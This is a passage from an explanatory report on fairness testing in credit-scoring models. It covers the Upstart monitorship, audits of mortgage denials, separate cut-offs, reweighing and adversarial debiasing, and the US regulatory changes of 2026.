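Under the disparate impact doctrine as Relman Colfax applied it, a lender whose model puts a protected group at a disadvantage should switch to a "less discriminatory alternative", a model that serves its business needs about as well and causes a smaller gap. To look for one, the monitor trained many versions of Upstart's core model, leaving out different combinations of inputs and adjusting its settings, and measured each version's accuracy and approval gaps.

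It measured accuracy with Upstart's own confidential error score, which combines default and early repayment. Upstart calculates it by cross-validation, which splits the loans into equal parts, trains the model on all but one part and tests it on the part left out, until every part has had its turn. The average over five parts had a standard error of 10 points. The monitor therefore accepted an alternative if its average error was no more than 10 points worse than the current model's. It published details of two candidates:

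| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Adverse impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at least 0.90 |
| Applicants taking up a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Forecasts of default alone | As accurate | Fewer false alarms, more missed defaults |

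Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so it would have gained directly from either alternative model, while its partners could have expected smaller profits. The profit figures assume that the current model's forecasts are exactly right, which makes any other model look worse. But the current model forecast too many defaults on loans from 2017 and early 2018, as did both alternatives.

Relman Colfax judged that Model 2 would probably have been acceptable but did not recommend Model 4. Upstart had updated its model by then, so the monitor recommended using the search method for future updates instead of adopting a particular replacement.

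### The dispute over lost accuracy

Upstart rejected the 10-point margin but accepted nearly everything else, including the 0.90 threshold and a search for alternatives whenever a ratio falls below it. Upstart's own practice is to test two models on the same parts of the data and check whether one is consistently better.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the current model's errors on five parts are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and the alternative's are 5 points higher on each. The current model's average is 500 with a standard error of about 7, so the monitor would accept the alternative's average of 505. Upstart would reject the alternative because it is worse on all five parts.

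Upstart's statistical argument is stronger. Some batches of loans are harder to predict than others, and comparing models on the same batches removes that variation. The monitor's margin measures how much one model's score varies from batch to batch, and it shrinks as testing increases. Relman Colfax itself calculated that the margin would be about 5 points with 15 test results, the number Upstart uses, although it thought that figure too narrow. With a 5-point margin, Model 2 would only just have passed.

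The monitor's main point, though, was that a consistent loss can still be too small to matter. It trained a pair of models on older loans, and the fairer one was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same years but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This evidence is limited because the monitor had used data up to 2021 to choose which inputs to drop, and because the test used a simplified version of Upstart's model.

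Neither side directly measured how large a loss of accuracy would harm the business. The best clue is that Upstart usually skips an update that gains less than about one point, because it considers the gain too small to justify the update. By that standard, Upstart could tolerate a loss of one point but not 4.8. Upstart also argued that its investors care more about accuracy than an ordinary bank does. Relman Colfax replied that some other lenders tolerate larger losses than it was asking Upstart to accept.

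The final report, in March 2024, records an impasse. The monitor, Relman Colfax, accepted that a court might side with Upstart, and had said in its 2022 report that it knew of no ruling in directly comparable circumstances. It warned that a lender that insists on equal accuracy will rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, because its existing model has been tuned for accuracy. Upstart said its approach could still narrow gaps substantially, but the monitor had not verified this. Upstart had also developed a newer search technique, in which a second model looks for gaps in the first model's output and training then reduces them. Citing cost, it planned to use the technique against approval gaps only when the ratio was below 0.80.

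### What the monitor did not measure

Relman Colfax's reports compare approvals and prices by group, but they give no false-alarm or missed-default rates by race, and their accuracy tests pool all borrowers. The monitor had said it would reject an alternative model that predicted risk much less accurately for a protected group, but it never ran that check on the model it favoured, because Upstart had already moved on.

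Upstart runs tests of this kind. The CFPB required them in a 2020 letter that set conditions for Upstart's lending programme, and Upstart had to report accuracy by group to the agency. Upstart also tests whether its model overestimates default for a protected group relative to others. The monitor's reports don't include the results.

It is therefore unknown whether the model wrongly refused Black applicants more often than white ones. It could have overestimated their risk, or underestimated it, as the rebuilt model did for the 2019 loans that Coots and colleagues studied. Even the unpublished tests could not fully answer this, because only approved applicants who took the loan have a repayment record. Relman Colfax pointed out that if an earlier version had wrongly refused some applicants, neither the current model nor any alternative could detect the mistake from these data.

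Upstart publicly called the approval gap an industry-wide problem "driven by decades of racial inequities, including credit scores", as quoted in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. That explanation is possible, but approval rates can't test it. If 10% of one group and 30% of another would default, a model that approved exactly the borrowers who would repay would have an approval ratio of 0.78, which fails either threshold.

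Equal approval rates can also hide unequal error rates, as in Hardt and colleagues' case of a lender that chooses carefully in one group and at random in another. Suppose each group has 900 good payers and 100 future defaulters, and the lender refuses 200 people in each. If it catches every defaulter in the first group, it wrongly refuses 100 good payers there and about 180 in the second. The ratio of approval rates is 1.00, but the false-alarm rates are 11% and 20%.

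### Mortgage denials in Chicago

This difficulty remains even when race is recorded rather than guessed. *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning* (Rathod, Chande and Nagda, 2026) examines 103,481 mortgage applications made in the Chicago area in 2023. Lenders denied 38.6% of Black applicants and 20.9% of white ones. Black applicants' average income was also 29% lower, so the researchers sorted applicants into five clusters by income, loan size, debt relative to income, and loan-to-value ratio, and compared approval rates within each cluster.

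This gave 45 comparisons by race, ethnicity and sex. They flagged every ratio below 0.80, which produced ten flags, all of them for race. These are the results for Black applicants in four of the clusters:

| Typical applicant in the cluster | Black applicants | Denied, Black | Denied, white | Ratio of approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments take 64% of income | 2,372 | 84.9% | 76.8% | 0.65 (flagged) |
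| Borrows 43% of the property's value | 2,146 | 44.8% | 20.3% | 0.69 (flagged) |
| Income of $519,000 | 125 | 26.4% | 10.2% | 0.82 |
| Income of $225,000 | 1,301 | 25.0% | 9.0% | 0.82 |

The ratio depends heavily on the overall approval rate. An 8-point difference in denial rates produces a flag in the heavily indebted cluster because few people of any race get a loan there, while a 16-point difference passes in the $225,000 cluster.

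Seven of the ten flags concern groups of 128 people or fewer, and the audit does not test whether chance could explain any of the flags. One of the seven covers 63 people of two or more minority races, of whom lenders approved 9. At the white approval rate, lenders would have approved about 15, and a shortfall that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The two flags for Black applicants and one for 1,075 Asian applicants cover far more people, and chance can't explain them.

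Rathod and colleagues conclude that discrimination persists among financially similar applicants, but their data support only the narrower claim that the four financial measures don't account for the whole gap. The clusters are broad, with nearly 49,000 people in the largest, so Black and white applicants in the same cluster may still differ in income or debt. The researchers acknowledge that the public mortgage data also omit credit scores. In the Federal Reserve's sample, Black people's average score was 28 points lower than white people's on a 100-point scale.

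The denials came from many lenders with different models and rules, and the file doesn't show who repaid. Albanesi and Vamossy could study repayment by recorded race only because they had matched federal mortgage data of this kind to credit records.

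## What lenders do about a weak segment: separate cut-offs for low-income areas

A lender with its own repayment records can go further than the Chicago audit and investigate why a segment is weak, since the repair depends on the cause.

| What the validator finds | Likely fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast and observed default rates differ year after year, but the ranking is as good as the forecasts imply | Miscalibration | Recalibrate the segment |
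| The ranking is poorer than the forecasts imply, on training loans and new loans alike | Model too simple for the segment | Add inputs or build a separate model |
| The ranking is good on training loans and poor on new ones | Overfitting | Simplify the model or train it on more loans from outside the segment |
| The segment has few defaults, or its credit files contain little information | Too little data | Human review and new data |

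The table leaves out gaps in approval rates because such a gap is not in itself a fault. ACPR (2026), a discussion paper from the French supervisor of banks and insurers, distinguishes disparity, bias and discrimination, and treats discrimination as a judgement that depends on norms and context.

Recalibration is the simplest repair. In the invented mortgage book, the model forecast that 4.0% of loans above 80% of the property's value would default, but 5.2% did. The bank can add a constant to the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), of every loan in that segment. Adding 0.27 raises a forecast of 4.0% to 5.2%. A loan forecast at 4.0% used to pass a 5% cut-off and now fails it, so recalibration can reduce approvals in a weak segment.

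Moving the cut-off for one segment fixes none of these faults. It changes who is harmed by the forecasting errors but doesn't make the forecasts more or less accurate.

### The Philadelphia Fed's test

Four researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia (Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, 2022) tested separate cut-offs for lower-income areas in *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*. They defined low- or moderate-income areas as regulators do under the Community Reinvestment Act, as census tracts whose median income is below 80% of the median for the surrounding metropolitan area.

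They used quarterly Equifax credit records from 2000 to 2021 for about one in 2,000 Americans with a credit file. They left out people already 90 or more days late, as builders of default models usually do. Anyone who fell that far behind on any account within two years counted as a defaulter. Among people up to date on their payments, 14.0% defaulted in lower-income areas and 7.8% elsewhere.

The researchers trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model on two years of records, skipped two years so that the outcomes would be known, and tested on the next two. They repeated this to get test results for 2004 to 2019. XGBoost was more accurate. Neither model used location as an input, and both had a lower AUC in lower-income areas.

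The researchers then imagined a lender that earns 1 unit on each loan repaid and loses 4 on each default, so it breaks even at a 20% risk of default. They call repayment the "positive" outcome, the reverse of this report's usage, so their "true positive rate" is 1 minus the false-alarm rate. Using the XGBoost model with the most profitable single cut-off, the lender would have refused 10% of good payers and approved 29% of defaulters. It would have refused 15% of good payers in lower-income areas, compared with 9% in other areas.

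To close that gap, they kept the cut-off for other areas and lowered the required score in lower-income areas until the false-alarm rate was about 9% in both. The Philadelphia Fed's *In Consumer Credit Markets, Can Fairness and Profits Rise Simultaneously?* gives the example of lowering the minimum score from 700 to 650. Separate cut-offs aim at equal opportunity, the rule that Hardt and colleagues described. The article instead describes the aim as giving the same treatment to people who are similarly likely to repay, wherever they live, but a single cut-off already does that if the forecasts are calibrated in both kinds of area.

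### What the lower cut-off cost

With XGBoost, closing the gap cost the lender about 0.6% of its profit. Meursault and colleagues also report how the lower cut-off changed outcomes for residents of lower-income areas:

| Per 100 residents of lower-income areas | One cut-off | Lower cut-off | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, repaid | 58.6 | 68.2 | +9.6 |
| Approved, defaulted | 2.3 | 4.1 | +1.8 |

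These figures do not fit the others. At a loss of 4 units per default, 9.6 extra good loans and 1.8 extra defaults would raise the lender's profit. The 9.6 is also too high for the change in the false-alarm rate. About 86 of every 100 residents are good payers, so cutting their rate from 15% to 9% would add only about 5 good loans. With 5 instead of 9.6, the lender's total profit would fall by about 0.5%, close to the reported cost. Most likely, the count of extra defaulters is about right and the count of extra good payers is too high or comes from different years. If so, about a quarter of the extra loans would default.

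The researchers mainly argue that a lender can make up the profit lost to the lower cut-off by improving its model at the same time. They scaled profits so that XGBoost with one cut-off earned 1,000. On that scale, logistic regression with one cut-off earned just under 990 and left a gap of 7 percentage points between the areas, while XGBoost with separate cut-offs earned just under 995 and left no gap.

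The lender in this comparison ends up better off than before, but it would do better still with XGBoost and a single cut-off. The gain from the better model makes the cost of separate cut-offs easier to accept but doesn't remove it. A lender that moved to machine learning years ago has no such gain to offset the cost. The researchers also tested going only a third or two-thirds of the way to equal false-alarm rates, and both options cost less.

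"Profit" here is a weighted count of loans that ignores interest rates, so a borrower approved on bad terms counts as a success. Like Blattner and Nelson, the researchers assume that people would treat a new loan as they treat their existing ones. They also pooled customers of many lenders, and one bank's customers may behave differently. Area income is also a crude marker, because a well-paid resident of a poor tract gets the lower cut-off while a poor family across the tract boundary does not.

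The lower cut-off also harms borrowers who get a loan because of it and then default. ACPR describes a similar tension in European rules. Customer-protection law often protects people by having the lender refuse them credit, while the EU's AI Act puts more weight on the harm of being excluded from credit.

### Cut-offs by area and cut-offs by race

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B bar US lenders from using race in any part of a credit decision, even to favour a group they once excluded. A lower cut-off for Black applicants, like the rules that Hardt and colleagues modelled, would use race directly.

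The law does not list neighbourhood income as a forbidden trait, and the Community Reinvestment Act encourages banks to lend in the tracts that Meursault and colleagues studied. But that encouragement does not by itself permit lenders to hold residents of those tracts to a different standard. Because location is closely tied to race, lenders usually treat it as a proxy for race and leave it out of their decisions. A lender with area cut-offs could face a claim that it had used race indirectly, and the researchers leave open whether US law would allow the policy.

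One proposal is to test separate cut-offs through special purpose credit programs, an exception in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. As the law stood in 2022, a lender could set up such a program for people who would otherwise be refused or pay more, and could consider race in deciding who qualified. The lender had to show a need for the program, using its own data or outside research, and write a plan stating who would benefit, the lending standards and how long the program would last. It did not need advance approval from the CFPB. Fannie Mae had planned several programs for mostly Black areas that lenders had once refused to serve.

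The researchers also point out that nobody in other areas loses an approval, because the cut-off there stays the same. This reduces the risk of complaints from people outside the program, provided the lender has enough money for the extra loans. The journal version, *One threshold doesn't fit all* (2025), again recommends trying the idea in these programs.

### A separate model for the segment

If the model ranks a segment's borrowers poorly, the lender can build a separate model for that segment. Scorecard developers have long expected this to help, and one industry estimate put the gain at 5 to 10%. Bijak and Thomas (2012), in *Does segmentation always improve model performance in credit scoring?*, tested the idea on three sets of real customers. They divided the customers into groups with decision trees, built a logistic regression for each group, and compared the results with a single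 regression for all customers.

| Customers | Number | Went bad | Gini coefficient on held-out customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK bank, personal loans, 1994 | 7,835 | 1,395 | Single model ahead of two of the three tree methods by 3 to 5 points |
| Another UK bank, 1994–96 | 39,858 | 1,723 | About equal |
| European credit bureau, 2008–09 | 186,574 | 7,030 | About equal |

In the smallest set, the separate models had been ahead by 2 to 3 points on the training customers, so they had partly fitted noise. In the two larger sets, the groups created by the trees already separated good customers from bad ones quite well. Customers within each group were more alike, so the separate models could add less, and the total came out the same.

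Bijak and Thomas then built an artificial case in which separate models do perform better. One characteristic raises risk in one group and lowers it in another, which a single regression without interaction terms cannot represent. Ordinary trees still failed to find the right split, because they group customers by default rate and so put together people whom the characteristic affects in opposite ways. A method that chose the groups and fitted their regressions at the same time did find it. Bijak and Thomas doubt that such reversals are common in real lending.

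Their study looked for splits that improve the ranking of all customers. A large gain in a segment with 2% of the customers would hardly change the overall Gini coefficient, so a separate model might still help a segment with a confirmed weakness. But Blattner and Nelson measured the gain within the groups of minority and low-income mortgage applicants and found almost none.

### Fit against sample size

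A separate model fits its segment more closely but learns from fewer loans. Suppose a segment's true default rate is 6% and a model trained on the whole book predicts 5%. That forecast is wrong by one percentage point however many loans the segment has. The bank could instead use the segment's observed default rate, which is right on average but varies by chance. It could also blend the two, giving more weight to the observed rate as the number of loans in the segment grows.

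| Loans in the segment | Typical error, whole-book forecast | Typical error, segment's own rate | Typical error, best blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 point | 2.4 points | 0.9 points |
| 560 | 1.0 point | 1.0 point | 0.7 points |
| 5,000 | 1.0 point | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |

When a segment has fewer than about 560 loans, the whole-book forecast is usually closer than the segment's own figure, even though it is wrong for that segment. A full model has dozens of weights to estimate instead of one rate, so a segment needs many more loans before a separate model is more accurate. In practice the bank doesn't know how wrong the whole-book forecast is, so it also has to estimate the best blend of the two.

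### Bank-specific models a year later

The central bank of Brazil published a large comparison of this kind, *Forecasting Out-of-Time Credit Scoring Model Risk* (Yoshida, Schiozer and colleagues, 2026). It used loans to micro and small businesses, about 200,000 a month from 425 institutions. For each March and September from 2014 to 2017, the researchers trained one model on the whole financial system and six narrower models, one for each of the five largest lenders and one for all the others together. They then compared each narrow model with the system-wide one, 48 comparisons in all, and judged them by how strongly their forecasts correlated with actual defaults.

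| Loans used for the comparison | Contests won by the bank-specific model |
|---|---|
| The loans it was trained on | 46 of 48 |
| Held-out loans from the same month | 42 of 48 |
| Loans 12 months later | 26 of 48 |

A bank that tested only on held-out loans from the same month would have chosen its own model almost every time. A year later, that choice was right only slightly more than half the time. The bank-specific model performed better in all eight later comparisons at one bank but worse in seven of eight at another. In most comparisons the two models performed similarly, so choosing the wrong one usually made little difference.

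There were warning signs before some of the worst failures. One bank's own models for two dates had a correlation more than 40% lower on the held-out loans than on the training loans, a clear sign of overfitting. The distribution of those models' forecasts had also shifted sharply a year later, which a lender can see before any of the new loans default.

Yoshida and colleagues looked for a way to predict which of two models would forecast defaults better on new loans. Their best method scores the new loans with both models, treats the average of each loan's two forecasts as its true default probability, and simulates defaults from it 1,000 times. It then picks the model whose forecasts correlate better with the simulated defaults. This method chose correctly in 34 of 48 comparisons, while choosing the model that did better on held-out loans was correct in 30. The difference is small, and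 the comparisons aren't independent because they involve the same banks and overlapping years. The study also used business loans, and consumer loans may behave differently.

### Retraining for more equal approvals

A lender can also keep one model and one cut-off and change how the model learns. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) tests this on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. The default rate within a year was 15.2%. The approval ratio compares a disadvantaged group, defined by ethnicity and socioeconomic position, with the rest. No model used those traits as inputs.

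| Model | AUC | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| After reweighing | 1.1 points lower | 0.85 |
| After adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

The neural network ranked applicants better but widened the approval gap. With the logistic regression, the approval rate for good payers was 16.5 percentage points lower in the disadvantaged group.

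Reweighing changes how much each past loan counts in training. Each loan gets the weight

*w* = (share of loans in its group × share of all loans with its outcome) / share of loans with both.

In an invented example, group A has 800 loans and 80 defaults, and group B has 200 loans and 60 defaults. Overall, 14% of loans default. If outcomes were unrelated to group, B would have 28 defaults, so each of its 60 defaults gets a weight of 28/60, or 0.47. Each of its 140 repaid loans gets 172/140, or 1.23. Once group A's loans are weighted the same way, both groups default at 14%, and the model is less likely to treat facts that are common in group B as signs of risk. The lender needs to know each borrower's group to train the model but not to decide on an application.

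The weights work by misstating past default rates, which also distorts the model's forecasts. Group B's actual default rate is 30%, so a model trained on the weighted loans will tend to forecast too few defaults among people who resemble group B and too many among others. A lender that prices loans on those forecasts will lose money on some and overcharge for others.

Adversarial debiasing trains two models together. One forecasts default, and the other predicts each applicant's group from that forecast. Training penalises the first model when the second predicts well, so the first learns to make forecasts that reveal less about the group. Upstart's newer search for less discriminatory models works on a similar principle. If the aim is equal error rates instead of equal approval rates, the second model is also given data on who defaulted, so it can use only differences that remain among people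 with the same outcome.

Alcarva concludes that fairness and accuracy conflict less than people assume. The approval ratios support this only in part. Reweighing and adversarial debiasing both clear the 0.80 rule of thumb but miss the 0.90 that Relman Colfax used for Upstart. If adversarial debiasing started from the neural network, it lowered the AUC by 2.7 points, more than twice as much as reweighing did. The AUC also does not measure whether the forecasts are still right for each group, and reweighing is most likely to do damage there.

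Calibration was already poor before any repair. The logistic regression had a Brier score of 0.162, worse than the 0.129 that would have come from forecasting 15.2% for every applicant. The results come from one lender and, as is common in such studies, provide little evidence about the applicants it refused.

### Thin files and forecasts that are hard to explain

New weights and cut-offs add no information when an applicant's credit file is nearly empty, so the lender needs other data, such as rent or phone payment records, or a person to review the case. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) argues that models using alternative data will sometimes be wrong about such applicants, who therefore need to be able to see why they were refused and challenge the decision. Refusals are easy to explain and challenge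 with a points-based scorecard, and much harder with a model made of hundreds of decision trees.

Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, combined the two. A logistic scorecard makes a forecast, and boosted trees then predict the scorecard's error and correct part of it. For each person, the researchers calculate how much of the result comes from the scorecard:

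share = scorecard forecast / (scorecard forecast + size of the correction).

They call a forecast fully interpretable if the share is at least 0.9 and driven by machine learning if it is below 0.7. They then check whether some groups' forecasts fall below 0.7 more often. A lender could approve every group at the same rate and still give some groups worse explanations.

The researchers tested this on household surveys of 23,524 people in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. The outcome was whether a person had a bank account, not whether they defaulted, and 14% had one. The researchers treat having an account as a stand-in for the decision whether to consider someone for credit at all.

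| Group | Share with forecasts driven by machine learning |
|---|---|
| Urban / rural | 48% / 66% |
| Secondary education or more / primary or less | 36% / 68% |
| Kenya / Uganda | 48% / 70% |
| Men / women | 59% / 59% |

Part of this pattern probably comes from the formula. If the scorecard forecasts 50% and the trees correct it by 3 points, the scorecard's share is 0.94. If it forecasts 5%, with the same correction, the share is 0.63. This arithmetic tends to put people who are unlikely to have a bank account in the less interpretable category. The formula cannot be the whole explanation, because the model also predicted accounts for women much less often than for men, yet there was no gap by sex.

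The hybrid's trees improved the ranking of people slightly, with an AUC of 0.869 against 0.854 for the scorecard alone. The hybrid also had a much better Brier score, 0.085 against 0.158, but correcting the scorecard's forecasts with a single S-shaped curve achieved nearly all of that improvement, lowering the scorecard's Brier score to 0.088.

The surveys contain no credit files, so the researchers call people thin-file if they have little education, no phone or no formal job. For this group, the hybrid's AUC was 0.840 and the scorecard's was 0.782. Only about 37 of these 1,559 people had a bank account, so the margins of error overlap widely.

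The pattern by group could reverse when the outcome is default. In Kanziga and colleagues' results for the Taiwan card clients, 69.5% of the people with fully interpretable forecasts defaulted, compared with 12.5% of those whose forecasts depended mainly on the trees. A group with more defaults would probably get more of the interpretable forecasts, and the less interpretable ones would go mostly to people the lender is likely to approve.

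## What the rules ask lenders to measure in the United States and the European Union

Most of the splits described so far are voluntary for American lenders. US bank supervisors publish guidance on checking models, but the current version does not specify any segments, and supervisors do not criticize banks for ignoring it. Until July 2026, a federal rule also gave every lender a legal reason to compare protected groups. That reason now remains mainly for mortgages and under state law. From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require companies that build credit-scoring systems to check their data for bias and, where appropriate, report performance for specific groups.

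### US guidance on reliability, 2011 and 2026

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on models. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The practice that Sudjianto and Zhang describe is based on this guidance.

In the version that the OCC (2011) sent to banks, validators review the model's design, monitor the model in use, and compare its forecasts with what happened. They should use several tests for this comparison, because some are better at checking the ranking of borrowers and others at checking the size of the forecasts. Banks should also test a model on a period its developers did not use, even if it does well on held-out loans. For example, the Brazilian banks' own models had an advantage on held-out loans but had lost most of it a year later.

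The validation chapter does not tell banks to split errors by segment. It comes closest when it addresses outcomes that fall outside the range the model implied. The bank should then find out whether the model omits an important factor, wrongly assumes a straight-line relationship, or misses an interaction between factors, or whether the result was due to chance. A validator can hardly do that without splitting the errors. For example, the model might omit the closure of a town's largest employer, assume a straight line where default risk climbs faster at high loan-to-value ratios, or miss an interaction between commission income and high loan-to-value ratios.

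On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced this text with SR 26-2, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which keeps the same three parts of validation but loosens much of the rest.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All supervised banks, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
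| If a bank ignores it | No statement | No supervisory criticism |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model |
| Validators | Generally people with no stake in the result | Rigour matters more than the organisation chart |
| Model risk | Adverse consequences, including damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Segments or protected groups to test | None named | None named |

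Management Solutions' *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a consultancy's comparison of the two texts, confirms that the newer text's promise of no criticism had no equivalent in the older one. Supervisors can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. A bank with a badly miscalibrated credit model could still face supervisory action, but not simply for failing to check its errors by region.

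The narrower definition of model risk also matters for fairness. When a model wrongly refuses someone who would have repaid, the applicant may lose a house, but the only financial consequence for the bank is a little lost interest income. The 2011 guidance also focused on harm to the bank, but its broader wording gave validators more room to raise wrongful refusals.

Banks below the $30 billion threshold have the most trouble testing their models by segment, because each segment contains few defaults. They are also the most likely to buy scores from a vendor. The new guidance covers them only if their models are unusually important or complex. It recommends that the banks it covers check a vendor's model against actual outcomes, even when the vendor keeps the formula secret.

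The guidance applies to boosted trees and neural networks but not to generative AI or AI agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. It therefore does not cover a program that uses a language model to read loan applications. It also excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, such as automatically refusing anyone without a certain document. In the OCC bulletin that accompanied the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies said they planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI.

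### The credit-scoring guidance that went with it

The same bulletin withdrew the OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), which guided examiners reviewing banks' use of scores and dealt with segments more directly. Examiners had found banks applying models to products, subsets of applicants and geographic areas they weren't developed for, without checking that the models worked there. A bank that took a model into a new market was to validate it beforehand or soon after, for example within three months. The OCC warned that a scorecard built on one bank's own customers could be more accurate in that bank's home market but poor elsewhere.

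The appendix explains how to read results by score band. In one example, a score of 200 means 60 good accounts for each bad one when the model is built but only 30 later, so the share of bad accounts at that score doubles from 1.6% to 3.2%. If the odds fall in the same proportion at every score, the model still ranks accounts as well as before but is no longer calibrated. If the odds also rise less steeply with the score than they did, the ranking has weakened too. A bank could check both calibration and ranking with a table of good and bad accounts by score.

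Checking each score band separately can also show that a model's default forecasts did not cause a loss. The OCC described mail offers that lost far more money than planned, although borrowers in each score range defaulted about as often as forecast. As an invented example, suppose a bank expects half its new customers to come from a band with 2% defaults and half from a band with 6%, for an average of 4%. If people with weaker scores are more likely to accept the offer, and 80% of customers come from the 6% band, the average rises to 5.2%. The forecast for each band was right, but the bank misjudged who would accept.

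The OCC's fairness test applied to each input separately. An input that disproportionately disadvantaged a protected group was acceptable if it was statistically related to repayment and had an understandable connection with creditworthiness. The OCC told banks to avoid inputs that barely affected the score but put a protected group at a significant disadvantage. This test is much more lenient than the search Relman Colfax ran for Upstart, which dropped useful inputs to see how much accuracy the model would lose. Testing inputs one at a time also works better for a scorecard with a dozen inputs than for a model with hundreds, because the larger model can combine several inputs into a proxy for race.

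The 1997 document also limited the use of separate scorecards. A bank could use one for people under 30 and another for everyone else, but the OCC would look closely at more than two age groups. Separate scorecards by race or sex were illegal, and a scorecard for people whose main language was Spanish risked being treated as a proxy for national origin.

Of this, the new guidance keeps only the general remark that using a model beyond its original purpose adds risk and may call for more analysis. The withdrawn text was nearly thirty years old and addressed only national banks, so losing it changes little for a bank that already tests its segments. But a validator trying to persuade a reluctant manager to run such tests can no longer cite it as current guidance.

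### The end of disparate impact under Regulation B

For almost fifty years, Regulation B gave lenders a stronger reason to compare groups. Under its "effects test", a practice with a disparate impact could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't meet as well by less harmful means. A lender that had never measured its approval rates by race could not know whether it was exposed to liability under this test.

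The CFPB removed the test in a rule that it published on April 22, 2026 and that took effect on July 21. In the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the agency gives three main reasons:

- The act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits but has no wording about effects. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and it relied on a phrase about making housing "otherwise" unavailable.
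- The old test rested only on congressional committee reports from the 1970s, which are not law.
- Fear of liability may push lenders to take race into account when they design their policies, and may discourage new methods.

The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Critics replied that the Supreme Court had used the words "on the basis of" when it created the doctrine in a 1971 employment case. They also pointed out that the act lets courts consider whether a violation was intentional when setting punitive damages, which makes sense only if some violations are unintentional.

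The hardest comparison is with the part of the Fair Housing Act that covers lending. It closely resembles the credit law and also has no wording about effects, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB responds that the Court barely explained this step and relied on an earlier case about a school-aid law, where a neighbouring phrase did mention effects. The credit law has no such phrase. The distinction is reasonable, but accepting it would require a court to read two similar bans on lending discrimination in opposite ways.

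The Fair Housing Act still applies to mortgages, home-equity loans and loans for home improvements, so the federal position now depends on the loan and on the trait:

| Trait | Regulation B before July 21, 2026 (all loans) | Fair Housing Act (home loans only) |
|---|---|---|
| Race, colour, religion, national origin, sex | Effects test applied | Disparate-impact claims allowed |
| Age, marital status, income from public assistance | Effects test applied | Not covered |
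| Disability, having children | Not covered | Disparate-impact claims allowed |

After the CFPB's change to Regulation B, a mortgage lender still has a federal reason to compare approvals by race, but not by age. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, lenders no longer have a reason under Regulation B to compare outcomes by any trait. One exception is car dealers, because the Federal Reserve writes their equivalent rule, which the CFPB did not change.

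Enforcement has weakened too. In August, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission has stopped bringing disparate-impact claims. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation, although the Supreme Court's decision would remain in force without it. According to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, the OCC removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its fair-lending examinations.

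Intentional discrimination remains illegal, including through an input that looks neutral. The new commentary forbids proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected trait. The word "advantaging" could create legal risk for lenders that search for less discriminatory models. Relman Colfax compared versions of Upstart's model partly by their approval rates for Black applicants. None of the versions used race to judge an applicant, but someone could argue that a lender choosing among them by those approval rates intends to favour a group. Lenders that wrote to the CFPB asked it to confirm that they could keep testing themselves with estimated race, since state law and the Fair Housing Act still expose them to claims. The rule did not change the provisions on what information a lender may request.

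The CFPB also restricted special purpose credit programs, the exception researchers had hoped to use to test lower cut-offs. A for-profit lender may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. If it uses another protected trait, such as age, it must show that each participant would have been refused credit because of that trait. Showing that the person would have got worse terms elsewhere is no longer enough. The ban does not directly cover the Philadelphia researchers' cut-off, which depends on area income. But a lender accused of using area income as a stand-in for race can no longer defend the policy as a special purpose program for a racial group.

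### Two federal lawsuits

The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights group, sued first, in the federal court in Washington, DC. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* describes the complaint. The plaintiffs argue that the rule violates the act and that the CFPB made it improperly, with a 32-day comment period that spanned a holiday and a faulty analysis of costs. Relman Colfax, Upstart's former monitor, is one of the firms representing them. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case.

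On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed another suit, in federal court in Massachusetts. They challenge the end of disparate impact, the limits on special purpose programs and a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The NCLC helps represent the plaintiffs, so its account of the rule is an opponent's.

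Both courts will have to interpret the act for themselves, because since 2024 federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. This also means that a borrower can still bring a disparate-impact claim under the act while the rule stands, but has to persuade a judge that the CFPB is wrong. The two courts have little precedent to draw on, since commenters on the rule identified only one federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit in the West, that has squarely held that the act allows such claims, and neither suit is in its territory.

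### State rules and the Earnest settlement

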